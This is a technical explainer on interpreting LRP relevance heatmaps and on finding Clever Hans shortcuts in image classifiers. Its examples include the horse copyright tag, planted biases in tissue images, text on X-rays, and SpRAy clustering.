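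Which areas are red or blue also depends on which class score LRP explains. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied a composite of rules to a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the heatmap changed with the class they explained, but when they used a single rule throughout the network, it highlighted much the same areas for both classes. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, do not find such similarity surprising, because a classifier detects all the important features in a picture, whichever class is being explained, and combines them into separate class scores only at the end. So if a watermark is red for "horse", it is worth checking whether it is just as red for "car".

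When the prediction is wrong, the heatmap for the true class can show which parts of the image counted against that class. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the Fisher vector model and the neural network a picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector model predicted "aeroplane", and its heatmap for "boat" contained strong negative relevance. The network's heatmap for "boat" had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck.

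### Display settings that change the picture

Software commonly divides each heatmap by its own largest absolute value. This makes the pattern visible in every picture but discards the scale, so a picture with a boat score of 20 and one with a score of 0.2 can look equally vivid. It also makes each pixel's colour depend on the strongest pixel in the picture. For example, if the strongest pixel on a horse has a relevance of 0.02, it is deep red when nothing else in the picture exceeds it, but gets only a tenth of the full colour when a copyright tag reaches 0.2. The horse then seems irrelevant, even though its relevance is unchanged.

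Hägele and colleagues assembled heatmaps of large tissue images from small patches. Normalising each patch separately would have made a patch with hardly any evidence of cancer look like one with a lot, so for their analyses they divided all the heatmaps by one global maximum. They normalised some illustrations locally, so the colours in those are not comparable between patches.

Another option is to clip extreme relevance values. The SignXAI library clips relevance at the 99th percentile by default, which gives the strongest 1 per cent of pixels the same full colour. Weaker regions become easier to see, but a small artifact may no longer stand out. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues planted a 5×5-pixel square in the corner of 200×200-pixel patches. Clipping would give 400 pixels in such a patch full colour, so the 25 in the square would look no stronger than the other 375.

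Smoothing a heatmap weakens small artifacts more than large regions. *Visualization Methods*, part of the documentation for the TruLens library, describes a Gaussian blur, with a default radius of 10, that helps the viewer focus on regions instead of single pixels. If that radius is the standard deviation, the peak of an isolated 5×5 spot falls to about 4 per cent of its height, while the middle of a 60×60 region hardly changes. A 5×5 watermark with five times the relevance per pixel of a 60×60 animal beside it would therefore look fainter than the animal.

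Taking absolute values keeps every strong region visible but makes evidence for and against the class look the same. The same choice arises when combining the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values into one number. These are usually summed, as in Zennit's *Getting started*. If red has a relevance of 0.5, green −0.5 and blue 0, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant, whereas the absolute values add up to 1. Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to combine the three, so they tried ten ways.

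*Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) shows that a heatmap's resolution also depends on where the backward pass stops. In the Fisher vector model, LRP can trace relevance only as far as small image patches, and the flat rule then spreads it evenly over each patch. Heatmaps of that model are therefore coarser than those of the neural network, and some relevance from the edge of an object lands on its surroundings.

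### When the boat counts against "boat"

In several of the Fisher vector heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues show for "boat", the water is red and some of the boats are blue. They attribute this to the boats hiding the water, which the model treats as evidence for the class. A person in front of the water gets strongly negative relevance, although people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. For "aeroplane", trees and even parts of the aeroplane are blue where they block the sky. The neural network's heatmaps do not have this pattern, and in them people on board often have positive relevance for "boat".

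Blue on the object is thus a useful warning sign. Red water alone could mean that the model uses the water in addition to the boat, but a blue hull suggests that the model would give a higher boat score if the hull did not cover the water. Painting water over the hull would test this inference, because the boat score should then rise. Painting the hull grey would be a poor test, because the water would still be hidden.

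Whether a heatmap can show blue (negative relevance) depends on the propagation rule. The Fisher vector heatmaps use the epsilon rule, which preserves negative contributions. The positive-only rule cannot produce negative relevance from a positive class score, so it could not have made the hull blue.

Negative relevance in the background also matters, because a street that counts against "boat" can tip the decision towards "car", just as water can tip it towards "boat". *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a training method that penalises both positive and negative background relevance. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* reports that preliminary attempts to do this with the gamma and alpha-beta rules failed to make networks resistant to background bias. It attributes the gamma rule's failure to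 neglect of negative evidence, though the rule only reduces the influence of such evidence. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* concludes that pixels with negative contributions are important to the decision and help to locate the object.

### The outside-inside relevance ratio

Looking at heatmaps one by one does not show whether one model uses more background than another. For that comparison, Bach and colleagues introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio in their 2015 paper on Fisher vectors. It requires a bounding box, the upright rectangle that annotators draw tightly around an object. The ratio is the mean positive relevance per pixel outside the box divided by the mean inside:

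$$\mu = \frac{T_{\text{out}} / N_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}} / N_{\text{in}}}$$

*T* is the total positive relevance in each region, and *N* is the number of pixels there. The ratio is 1 when relevance is spread evenly over the picture, and lower values suggest that the model relies more on the object.

Suppose a 100×100-pixel picture has a box of 2,000 pixels around the object, with 60 per cent of the positive relevance inside the box and 40 per cent outside. The mean relevance per pixel is 0.6/2,000 = 0.0003 inside and 0.4/8,000 = 0.00005 outside, so the outside-to-inside ratio is about 0.17. This low ratio makes the heatmap look firmly object-centred even though 40 per cent of the relevance lies outside the box, because that relevance is averaged over four times as many pixels.

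The share of relevance inside the box, *s*, follows from the ratio only if one also knows the fraction *a* of the picture that the box covers:

$$s = \frac{a}{a + \mu(1 - a)}$$

A ratio of 0.17 means that about 86 per cent of the relevance lies inside the box if the box fills half the picture, 60 per cent if it fills a fifth, and 40 per cent if it fills a tenth. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) presents these ratios for a neural network and concludes that context seems unimportant for aeroplanes and sheep because most of the relevance lies inside the box. Most of it may lie there, but a low ratio alone does not establish that.

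The definition also changed. In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues count only the pixels with positive relevance in each region. Suppose that in the example above, 1,000 pixels inside the box and 500 outside have positive relevance. The means become 0.0006 and 0.0008, and the ratio rises from 0.17 to 1.33. The new ratio makes it look as though the model favours the background, even though the heatmap is the same, so ratios from the two papers are not comparable.

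Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the share inside the box, partly because the ratio causes numerical problems with extreme box sizes, such as a box that fills the picture and leaves no pixels outside. Their size-weighted version divides the share by the fraction of the picture that the box covers, which gives 0.6/0.2 = 3 in the example. An evenly spread heatmap always scores 1 on this version. Without the weighting, it would average 0.32 on PASCAL VOC and 0.55 on ImageNet, where objects tend to fill more of the frame. An average share of 0.55 on ImageNet therefore does not show that a model prefers the object.

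Both measures depend on the propagation rules, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues could use the share to rank the rules. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that LRP can locate objects better than every other method it tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The results also varied with the network's architecture. Lapuschkin and colleagues generally found higher ratios for the Fisher vector model than for the neural network, but they used the epsilon and flat rules for the Fisher vector model and the alpha-beta rule for the network, so some of the gap may come from the rules.

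A low share of relevance on the object could mean that the heatmap is bad or that the model relies on the background, and the share alone is not enough to determine which. Ranking LRP rules by this share therefore assumes that the network uses the object, while ranking models by it, as Bach and colleagues do, assumes that LRP shows what those models use. Arras and colleagues similarly warn that such scores can mislead on real photographs, where nobody can guarantee that the model ignores the surroundings.

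A few extreme pixels can also dominate a sum of relevance. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) avoids this by selecting the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the object's bounding box contains, and measuring what share of them fall inside the box. This is sensible for comparing attribution methods but unhelpful for finding small artifacts. Suppose a 25-pixel watermark holds 40 per cent of the relevance and the rest is spread over the 2,000 pixels of the box. The watermark accounts for only 25 of the top 2,000 pixels, so the heatmap scores almost 99 per cent.

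### Slanted objects and segmentation masks

A bounding box contains some background unless the object is an upright rectangle. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed during take-off. An aeroplane modelled as a bar 100 pixels long and 10 wide fills its box when level. Tilted by 45 degrees, it needs a box about 78 pixels square and covers only a sixth of it. Any relevance on the sky inside the box counts as relevance on the aeroplane, so the ratio understates the use of background in images where sky is the suspected cue.

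A measure based on a bounding box alone counts relevance on background inside the box as if it were on the object. A segmentation mask, which marks the object pixel by pixel, removes this error. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used masks to compare two ways of training networks to keep their attributions inside the box. One encouraged the attributions to fill the box evenly, background included. The other only required them to be somewhere inside it. The paper also measured what fraction of the positive attribution inside the box lay on the object itself.

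Masks take longer to draw, and they do not always separate reliance on the object from reliance on the background. A watermark printed across a dog lies inside the dog's mask, so relevance on the watermark is counted as relevance on the dog. The outline of a hull is a contrast between hull and water, so a model that recognises boats by their shape may well have relevance on both sides of the outline. Relevance outside the mask may also lie on another object, such as the chairs around a dining table, rather than on scenery.

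### Average heatmaps

Researchers check whether a pattern holds for a whole class by resizing the heatmaps to a common shape and averaging them pixel by pixel. When Bach and colleagues did this, the Fisher vector averages were warm along the bottom of the frame for boats, where water usually is, and in the bottom left corner for horses, where a copyright tag often appears. Hägele and colleagues used the same method to find the corner square they had planted.

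An average heatmap reveals an artifact only if it stays in roughly the same position across images. If a fifth of the images have a tag in one corner, the average shows a fifth of the tag's relevance there. If the tag is equally likely to be in any of 50 places, the average shows only 1/250 of its relevance in each, which is too little to notice. A warm area in the average may also come from the object itself. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a model that uses the object should produce a warm centre.

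Averaging signed relevance can hide a region that counts for the class in some pictures and against it in others. Hägele and colleagues therefore averaged absolute values for tissue patches whose labels depended only on the cell at the centre. Their network's average relevance was concentrated at the centre of the patch, regardless of where else cancer cells might be. A second network, trained on random crops of the same patches, had its relevance spread more evenly.

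### Context or artifact?

Even if the heatmaps, the measurements and the averages all indicate that a model relies on the background, whether that is a fault depends on what the region is and how people will use the model. The heatmap alone can't settle this, because it can show rails and a copyright tag in the same red. Bach and colleagues consider it sensible for a model to treat rails as evidence of a train and tableware as evidence of a dining table.

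In medicine, judging whether relevance on the background is legitimate can require an expert. Pathologists consider the tissue around a cell, so relevance there may be legitimate. Hägele and colleagues found small positive relevance on lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in two of the five melanoma images that a pathologist had annotated cell by cell. Lymphocytes are real tissue and often accompany tumours, so they are context rather than an artifact. But a network that learns to treat them as cancer could raise false alarms wherever they gather for another reason. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires knowledge of both the biology and the intended use.

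### A reading procedure

The following order keeps the choices that affect the picture ahead of the conclusions drawn from it.

1. Choose the propagation rules and the class score before looking at the suspect pictures. Keep the rules the same across pictures and, where possible, across models.
2. Draw signed relevance with the neutral colour at zero and without blur or clipping. Note the class score and the largest pixel value, since normalisation hides both. A second, clipped version can bring out weaker regions.
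3. Look for red off the object and blue on it. Check the corners and borders at full resolution.
4. Explain the strongest rival class for the same picture. A region that is equally red for both classes does little to explain the choice between them.
5. Measure the share of positive relevance on the object, with a mask if there is one, and report it next to the share of the picture that the object covers. Measure negative relevance separately.
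6. Repeat this on many pictures, including some that the model gets wrong, and average the heatmaps for each class, once with signs and once with absolute values.
7. Ask someone who knows how the pictures were collected whether the suspicious region is context or an artifact, and whether it will still accompany the class where the model will be used.
8. Write the suspicion down as a prediction that an intervention could refute, for example that the boat score will fall if sand replaces the water.

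## Which artifacts have individual heatmaps exposed?

The best-known artifact exposed by a heatmap is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. Bach and colleagues reported it in 2015, and Lapuschkin and colleagues, largely the same team, described it more fully in 2019. They also edited the tag out of one picture and into another, so the evidence does not come from the heatmap alone. The evidence beyond heatmaps varies for later cases, which come from medicine and from foundation models (large pretrained models that other developers build on).

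### The horse and the copyright tag

A PASCAL VOC photograph can contain several kinds of object, so the Fisher vector model consists of 20 separate detectors, one per class. The horse detector, for example, only decides whether a photograph contains a horse. The neural network has one output per class. It learned first from ImageNet and then from PASCAL VOC photographs, a second stage of training called fine-tuning.

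The two models scored about equally well on horses in testing, with an average precision of 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector model and 81.60 per cent for the network. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector model was far behind, at 59.99 per cent against 72.12 per cent, so horses were one of its stronger classes.

In a picture of a horse and rider, the heatmap for the network showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the Fisher vector model showed almost all of it in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse pictures in the data.

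When they edited the tag out, the horse detector no longer detected a horse, and the strong relevance in the corner disappeared. For the opposite test, they made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The detector correctly found no horse in it, but detected one once they added the tag.

These edits establish that the detector relied on the tag in these pictures, because changing only the tag changed its decision. The network is a useful control for the first edit. Its prediction and heatmap hardly changed when the tag was removed, so the editing probably did no general damage to the picture. The second edit has no such control. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may already have brought the car picture close to the detector's threshold, and a car in a garage would have been a harder test.

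The edits do not show how much of the detector's overall performance came from the tag. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. If one picture in twenty showed a horse, a detector that responded to the tag and otherwise guessed would have an average precision of roughly 30 per cent, far below this detector's 80, so it must have used other features too. Many of the remaining horse pictures come from show-jumping events, and their heatmaps show that the hurdles also counted as evidence for "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues think the model would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data. That may be true of a horse in an empty field, but they did not measure it, and the edits alone do not support so broad a claim.

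### A common retelling

The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, while the neural network ignored it. The task was to detect each of 20 classes separately, and the car appears only in the insertion test. Later accounts often wrongly describe a neural network that had to tell horses from cars. Clark and colleagues, for example, refer to a "horse vs. car classification task".

Lapuschkin and colleagues summarise the insertion test as a change from "car" to "horse", so the confusion is understandable, but their detailed account covers only the horse detector's outputs. In a two-class task, evidence for "horse" is also evidence against "car", whereas with separate detectors the tag can add "horse" to the output without removing "car".

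The retelling also makes the case look like direct evidence about neural networks. In 2015, Bach and colleagues instead concluded that deep networks decide by the object and ignore its context.

### Boats, sky and living rooms

The evidence about boats is weaker. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the Fisher vector model relied on water in almost all of the boat pictures, but they describe no edit that removed the water or moved a boat ashore. The closest thing to a test is a single picture of a shipwreck on land, which the model mistook for an aeroplane, but a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in other ways besides the missing water.

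Bach and colleagues tested whether the Fisher vector heatmaps were informative in general by replacing parts of each picture's description with random values, starting with the most relevant parts. The class score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order, which supports the heatmaps on average. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the test provides no specific evidence about water.

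Bach and colleagues also computed the outside-inside relevance ratio for every class. For the Fisher vector model, boats and aeroplanes had notably high ratios, probably because of the surrounding water and sky. Chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear in furnished rooms, also had high ratios. Bicycles, cars and motorbikes had low ratios. They suggest this is because all three appear in streets, so a detector can't use the street to distinguish between them.

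The ratio for sheep was also low, but the heatmaps showed that the model used the texture of the wool and not the animal's shape. The ratio can therefore be low even when the model relies on a shortcut, if the shortcut is on the object itself. Horses are on neither list, despite the tag. A small tag in a fifth of the pictures has a limited effect on a class average, so the ratio would probably not have revealed it.

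Among the network's ratios, those for indoor objects such as chairs, dining tables and sofas stood out. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because these objects appear together so often that the network has trouble separating them, and features of a table can count as evidence for a chair. They also speculate that a model performs better on classes where it uses less context. Boats and aeroplanes are exceptions for the Fisher vector model, which scored well on both while using a lot of context. One of the paper's two trend lines for that model excludes these classes.

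### Why did the network ignore the tag?

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the design of the Fisher vector model, which computes separate statistics for the whole picture, three strips and four quadrants. A tag that is always at the bottom left therefore has its own entries in the model's description of the picture, and training can give those entries a large weight. The PASCAL VOC training set is also small and not very varied.

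The network, by contrast, started with features learned from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. Fine-tuning could build on these features and rely less on other cues. The network's input images were also smaller, with a longest side of 256 pixels compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector model, which may have made the tags harder to detect. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them. Training the same network without ImageNet would be one way to test the first.

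Later findings undermine the 2015 conclusion about deep networks. The 2019 paper reports that the same network used the padding at the borders of aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had missed when inspecting the heatmaps by eye. Two years later, the horse tags were found to have high relevance for another convolutional network.

### A convolutional network that highlighted the tag

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and explained its "horse" score for two pictures. To find out whether relevance on the tag was a stable feature of the network or an accident of its exact weights, they used a method from *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020).

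The method replaces the single trained network with many slightly different versions of it. One way to produce these is dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but leaving it on afterwards gives a different version on every run. LRP then produces a heatmap for each version, often about 100 in all, and the software sorts each pixel's values.

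The 5th-percentile heatmap shows, for each pixel, the relevance value that 95 per cent of the heatmaps exceed. A pixel with positive relevance in 97 of 100 heatmaps stays red, but one with positive relevance in 80 and negative relevance in 20 turns blue. In one of the 2020 examples, an ordinary LRP heatmap for "castle" put positive relevance on a lamppost as well as on the castle. In the 5th-percentile heatmap, the lamppost was blue and only the castle stayed red. Bykov and colleagues also found that deleting the most relevant pixels first lowered the class score faster when the 5th-percentile heatmap ranked the pixels than when ordinary LRP did.

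Bykov and colleagues report that the tag had high relevance in the 5th-percentile heatmaps of both horse pictures, though the caption names the tag for one picture and the rider for the other. They conclude that the network had learned the Clever Hans strategy. The percentiles add evidence that the relevance on the tag did not depend on one particular set of weights.

The percentiles cannot correct an error that all the heatmaps share. If LRP tends to highlight sharp, high-contrast lettering, it will do so in all 100 versions, and the tag will still be red at the 5th percentile. Clark and colleagues found that LRP puts extra relevance on watermarks even in networks that never saw one in training, so this possibility needs to be ruled out. Bykov and colleagues do not describe a test in which they removed the tag, so the evidence that VGG-16 relied on it is weaker than the evidence against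 the Fisher vector model.

It is also unclear why this network highlighted the tag when the earlier one did not. The two differed in architecture, training, and how the pictures were cropped and resized, and Bykov and colleagues did not vary these one at a time.

### Three biases in tissue images

In 2020, Hägele and colleagues built three biases into sets of microscope images and tested whether LRP would reveal them. For each bias, they fine-tuned GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, to distinguish tissue with cancer from tissue without it, and compared the results with those of networks without the bias.

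One bias was a 5×5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch, so close in colour to the stained tissue that it was hardly visible in some patches. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on test patches that had the same square, and its heatmaps highlighted the corner instead of the cells.

Besides the heatmap, the best evidence here is that the researchers had added the square themselves. The perfect score was also suspicious, because on unaltered images of three types of cancer, their networks had F1-scores between 0.87 and 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cancer patches found, and 1 is perfect). The paper does not describe a test on cancer patches without the square, which would have directly measured reliance on the square. This is also an easy case, because the square was on every cancer patch and no others, whereas the copyright tag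 was on only a fifth of the horse pictures.

The second bias came from the 2,116 patches of breast tissue, each labelled only by its central cell. The network's focus on the centre fit these labels, but when it had to find cancer anywhere in a larger image, it sometimes missed cancer cells away from the centre of a patch. These misses are evidence about the network's behaviour that does not depend on the heatmaps.

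The area under the ROC curve improved by 5 per cent for the network trained on random crops. Elsewhere in the paper, this area measures how well positive relevance identifies the cancer cells a pathologist marked. If it does here too, the improvement partly measures the heatmaps again. The crops were also smaller than the original patches (120 pixels across instead of 200), so the random position was not the only change.

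For the third bias, Hägele and colleagues left necrosis (dead tissue) out of the training data for a melanoma network. Necrosis is common in such images but does not by itself indicate cancer. In images that contained necrosis, the network's heatmaps showed large parts of it in red, as evidence for cancer. On five test images with marked areas of necrosis, about half of the areas had positive relevance on average. A network trained on images that included necrosis correctly distinguished the cancerous regions.

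This third problem differs from reliance on an artifact because the network had never learned how to classify necrosis, rather than having learned to associate it with cancer. The heatmap helped to locate the tissue behind the false alarms. To find such a gap, someone has to look at images that contain the tissue the network never learned to classify.

Hägele and colleagues argue that one or a few heatmaps are enough to detect each of these biases, whereas measuring accuracy would reveal them only with a new set of labelled images. The experiments support this for people who know what to look for, but they don't show how often a pathologist who didn't know about the planted square would notice 25 red pixels in a corner.

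### Text on X-rays

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in models that, unlike the networks discussed so far, learn without class labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. An unsupervised model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other developers use as input for their own classifiers. If the representation depends on an artifact, all of those classifiers may depend on it too.

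Their medical case imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from a public collection on GitHub. They then trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images.

All the positive X-rays came from GitHub, and nearly all the negative ones came from the NIH. Labelling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have correctly classified 94 per cent of the training set.

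The classifier had a class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative X-rays) of 88.6 per cent. It got every NIH image right, but its class-balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative ones. The test set contained only 25 negative GitHub images, so that is about 10 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Even 20 per cent would be much worse than its result on the NIH images.

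To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two pictures as similar. It measures similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. Suppose that the first number responds to text and the second to lungs, and that two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their similarity is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7, of which the text accounts for 6. BiLRP traces each number back to the pixels with LRP, and then combines the results:

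$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the *k*-th number in the representation of picture *x*, and ⊗ pairs every pixel of one picture with every pixel of the other. The result is usually shown as the two pictures with lines connecting the regions that make them similar.

In two example pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines connected text-like annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that PubMedCLIP relies on text and that this explains the false alarms. The errors on the GitHub images support the view that the classifier used something typical of that collection, but they do not show that this was text, because the two collections may also differ in equipment, contrast or cropping. Erasing the text from the X-rays would have tested the explanation more directly.

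### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The same team's experiments on ordinary photographs come closer to such a test. They compared one general model, CLIP, which learns to match pictures to their captions, with two others, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. BiLRP suggested that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, whereas the other two models used the truck.

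Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and tested them again with a logo added to every picture. A classifier that uses the logo to identify garbage trucks should make errors on the other trucks. In a second task, with 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP suggested that all three models focused on people in the pictures, so the team tested the classifiers on only the pictures that contained people, rebalanced across the classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

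| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results closely match the BiLRP analysis. Adding the logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 percentage points and the other models' scores by at most 0.6, so the drop cannot be due only to the logo covering part of the truck. Almost all of the drop disappeared when the team removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Changing the images and changing the model both suggest that the text in the logo caused the drop.

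The fish results are less clear because pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, and the supervised network also lost 2 points on them. Those reasons can't easily explain Barlow Twins' loss of 7.5 points, but SimCLR lost 3.6, only slightly more than the supervised network.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these behaviors more to the training methods than to the data. Text in a picture often helps match it to its caption, so CLIP's training encourages it to use that text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on random crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in many of the crops. The models responded differently to the truck pictures, which fits this account, but they were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

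### An artifact without a location

In one case, Kauffmann and colleagues found an artifact that has no particular place in the picture. They examined a simple method for inspecting factory products, which scores a photograph by how much it differs from the most similar photographs of faultless products. Pixel heatmaps put most of the relevance on the actual defects but some on the background. They then extended LRP to divide the relevance by level of detail as well as by pixel. Most of the background relevance came from very fine detail, which depends heavily on how the software shrinks the original photographs.

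They tested this by switching to a shrinking algorithm that smooths the picture. The F1-score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the method missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent, although the pictures were arguably better. Blurring the input so that the method could no longer use the finest detail raised the F1-score under the new algorithm to 0.93.

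## How are artifacts found across thousands of heatmaps?

Researchers found the copyright tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes a lot of time and some luck. Checking a million heatmaps at five seconds each would take almost 1,400 hours. People also tend to look where they expect the answer to be. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the people who assembled PASCAL VOC overlooked the tags because they were focused on the objects. The team likewise missed an artifact in the aeroplane pictures when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes.

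Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy; Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) sorts heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. If a model often uses the same artifact, the heatmaps of the affected pictures should resemble each other and end up in the same group. Other methods test a whole model for its sensitivity to a named feature. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that these can't find an unexpected artifact, because somebody has to think of the feature first.

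### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy usually analyses one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. The original grid was 20×20, but 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph by linking each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* heatmaps that differ least from it cell by cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to the logarithm of the number of pictures, which is about 6 for 400 pictures if the logarithm is natural.
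4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian and use them to estimate the number of clusters.
5. Assign each heatmap to a cluster and inspect the clusters.

The Laplacian is a matrix, $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal matrix *D* holds each heatmap's number of links. To see why its eigenvalues reveal clusters, give every heatmap *i* a number $v_i$. Then

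$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If links connect all the heatmaps, directly or indirectly, then all the numbers must be equal, and the Laplacian has a single eigenvalue of zero. If the graph has two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number without adding to the sum, so there are two eigenvalues of zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

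If six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all the members of a group and none between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Real clusters are seldom completely separate. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is no longer zero, but it is still much closer to zero than the third is. The jump between the second and third eigenvalues, called an eigengap, suggests two clusters.

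The eigengap disappears when clusters overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points from four bell curves whose centres are 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 the gap still indicates four clusters, but at 0.8 no clear gap remains. For their image experiments they used a normalised Laplacian, which makes classes with different numbers of pictures comparable. They also plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items near each other.

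### Four strategies for "horse"

For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other. The tag probably forms two groups because it covers different cells of the grid after the pictures are resized to the same shape.

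Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran the analysis on the photographs and on the neural network's heatmaps, and both times the eigenvalues indicated a single group. The tag covers so few pixels that sorting the photographs by appearance did not separate those with the tag from the rest.

They then grouped the horse pictures by feature and compared the share each model detected. The Fisher vector model detected a much larger share of the pictures with the tag than of those without it, while the network detected about the same share of both. Both models seemed to do better when there were hurdles. The network may have benefited from the horse's pose, however, because its relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees, and many of the pictures with hurdles show a horse from the front in mid-jump. Comparing groups of pictures can show that performance varies with a feature, but another feature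 that occurs with it may be responsible.

### Aeroplanes and padding

The network that did not rely on the copyright tag relied on a different artifact, the padding its developers had added to the photographs. The network accepts only square pictures, so they extended each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. Aeroplane photographs often have clear sky at the edges, which makes the padding a uniform blue.

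For "aeroplane", the eigenvalues of the network's heatmaps had several unusually large gaps. One small cluster contained pictures whose relevance lay on the top and bottom borders. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the network treated a uniform border as evidence for an aeroplane, and compared six ways of making the test pictures square:

- repeating the edge pixels, as before
- mirroring the picture's content at the edge
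- cropping the picture to its largest central square
- padding with sky blue
- padding with one random colour
- padding with random pixel values (noise)

On aeroplane pictures, each of the five alternatives lowered the average aeroplane score compared with repeating the edge pixels. Noise lowered it the most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping and much less than a random colour. In two example pictures, sky blue raised the score slightly.

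The team repeated the test on about 4,700 pictures not labelled "aeroplane". Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score for these too, but padding with a suitable constant colour raised it. The colour had more effect on landscape pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than on portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. That fits the heatmaps, where the relevance was strongest at the top and bottom.

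The noise result alone would be weak evidence, because noisy borders are unlike anything in the training pictures and might lower any score. The sky-blue result is more convincing. Changing only the border raised the average aeroplane score for pictures of other things, so the network relied on the border to some extent. The tests did not measure how often the network would mistake something else for an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that it might raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky, which is plausible but would need its own test.

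The outside-inside relevance ratio had not revealed the network's use of the border. It was low for aeroplanes, which suggested that the network used the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues propose that the network used the border consistently but did not mainly depend on it, which would explain both findings.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet has 1,000, so Anders and colleagues added a score for ranking the classes automatically. It compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. For example, a cluster with points at 0 and 1 is much easier to separate from one with points at 10 and 11 than from one with points at 2 and 3, though all three have the same spread. The software computes this for several ways of dividing the heatmaps into clusters and averages the results. A high score means that a class contains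 well-separated groups of heatmaps.

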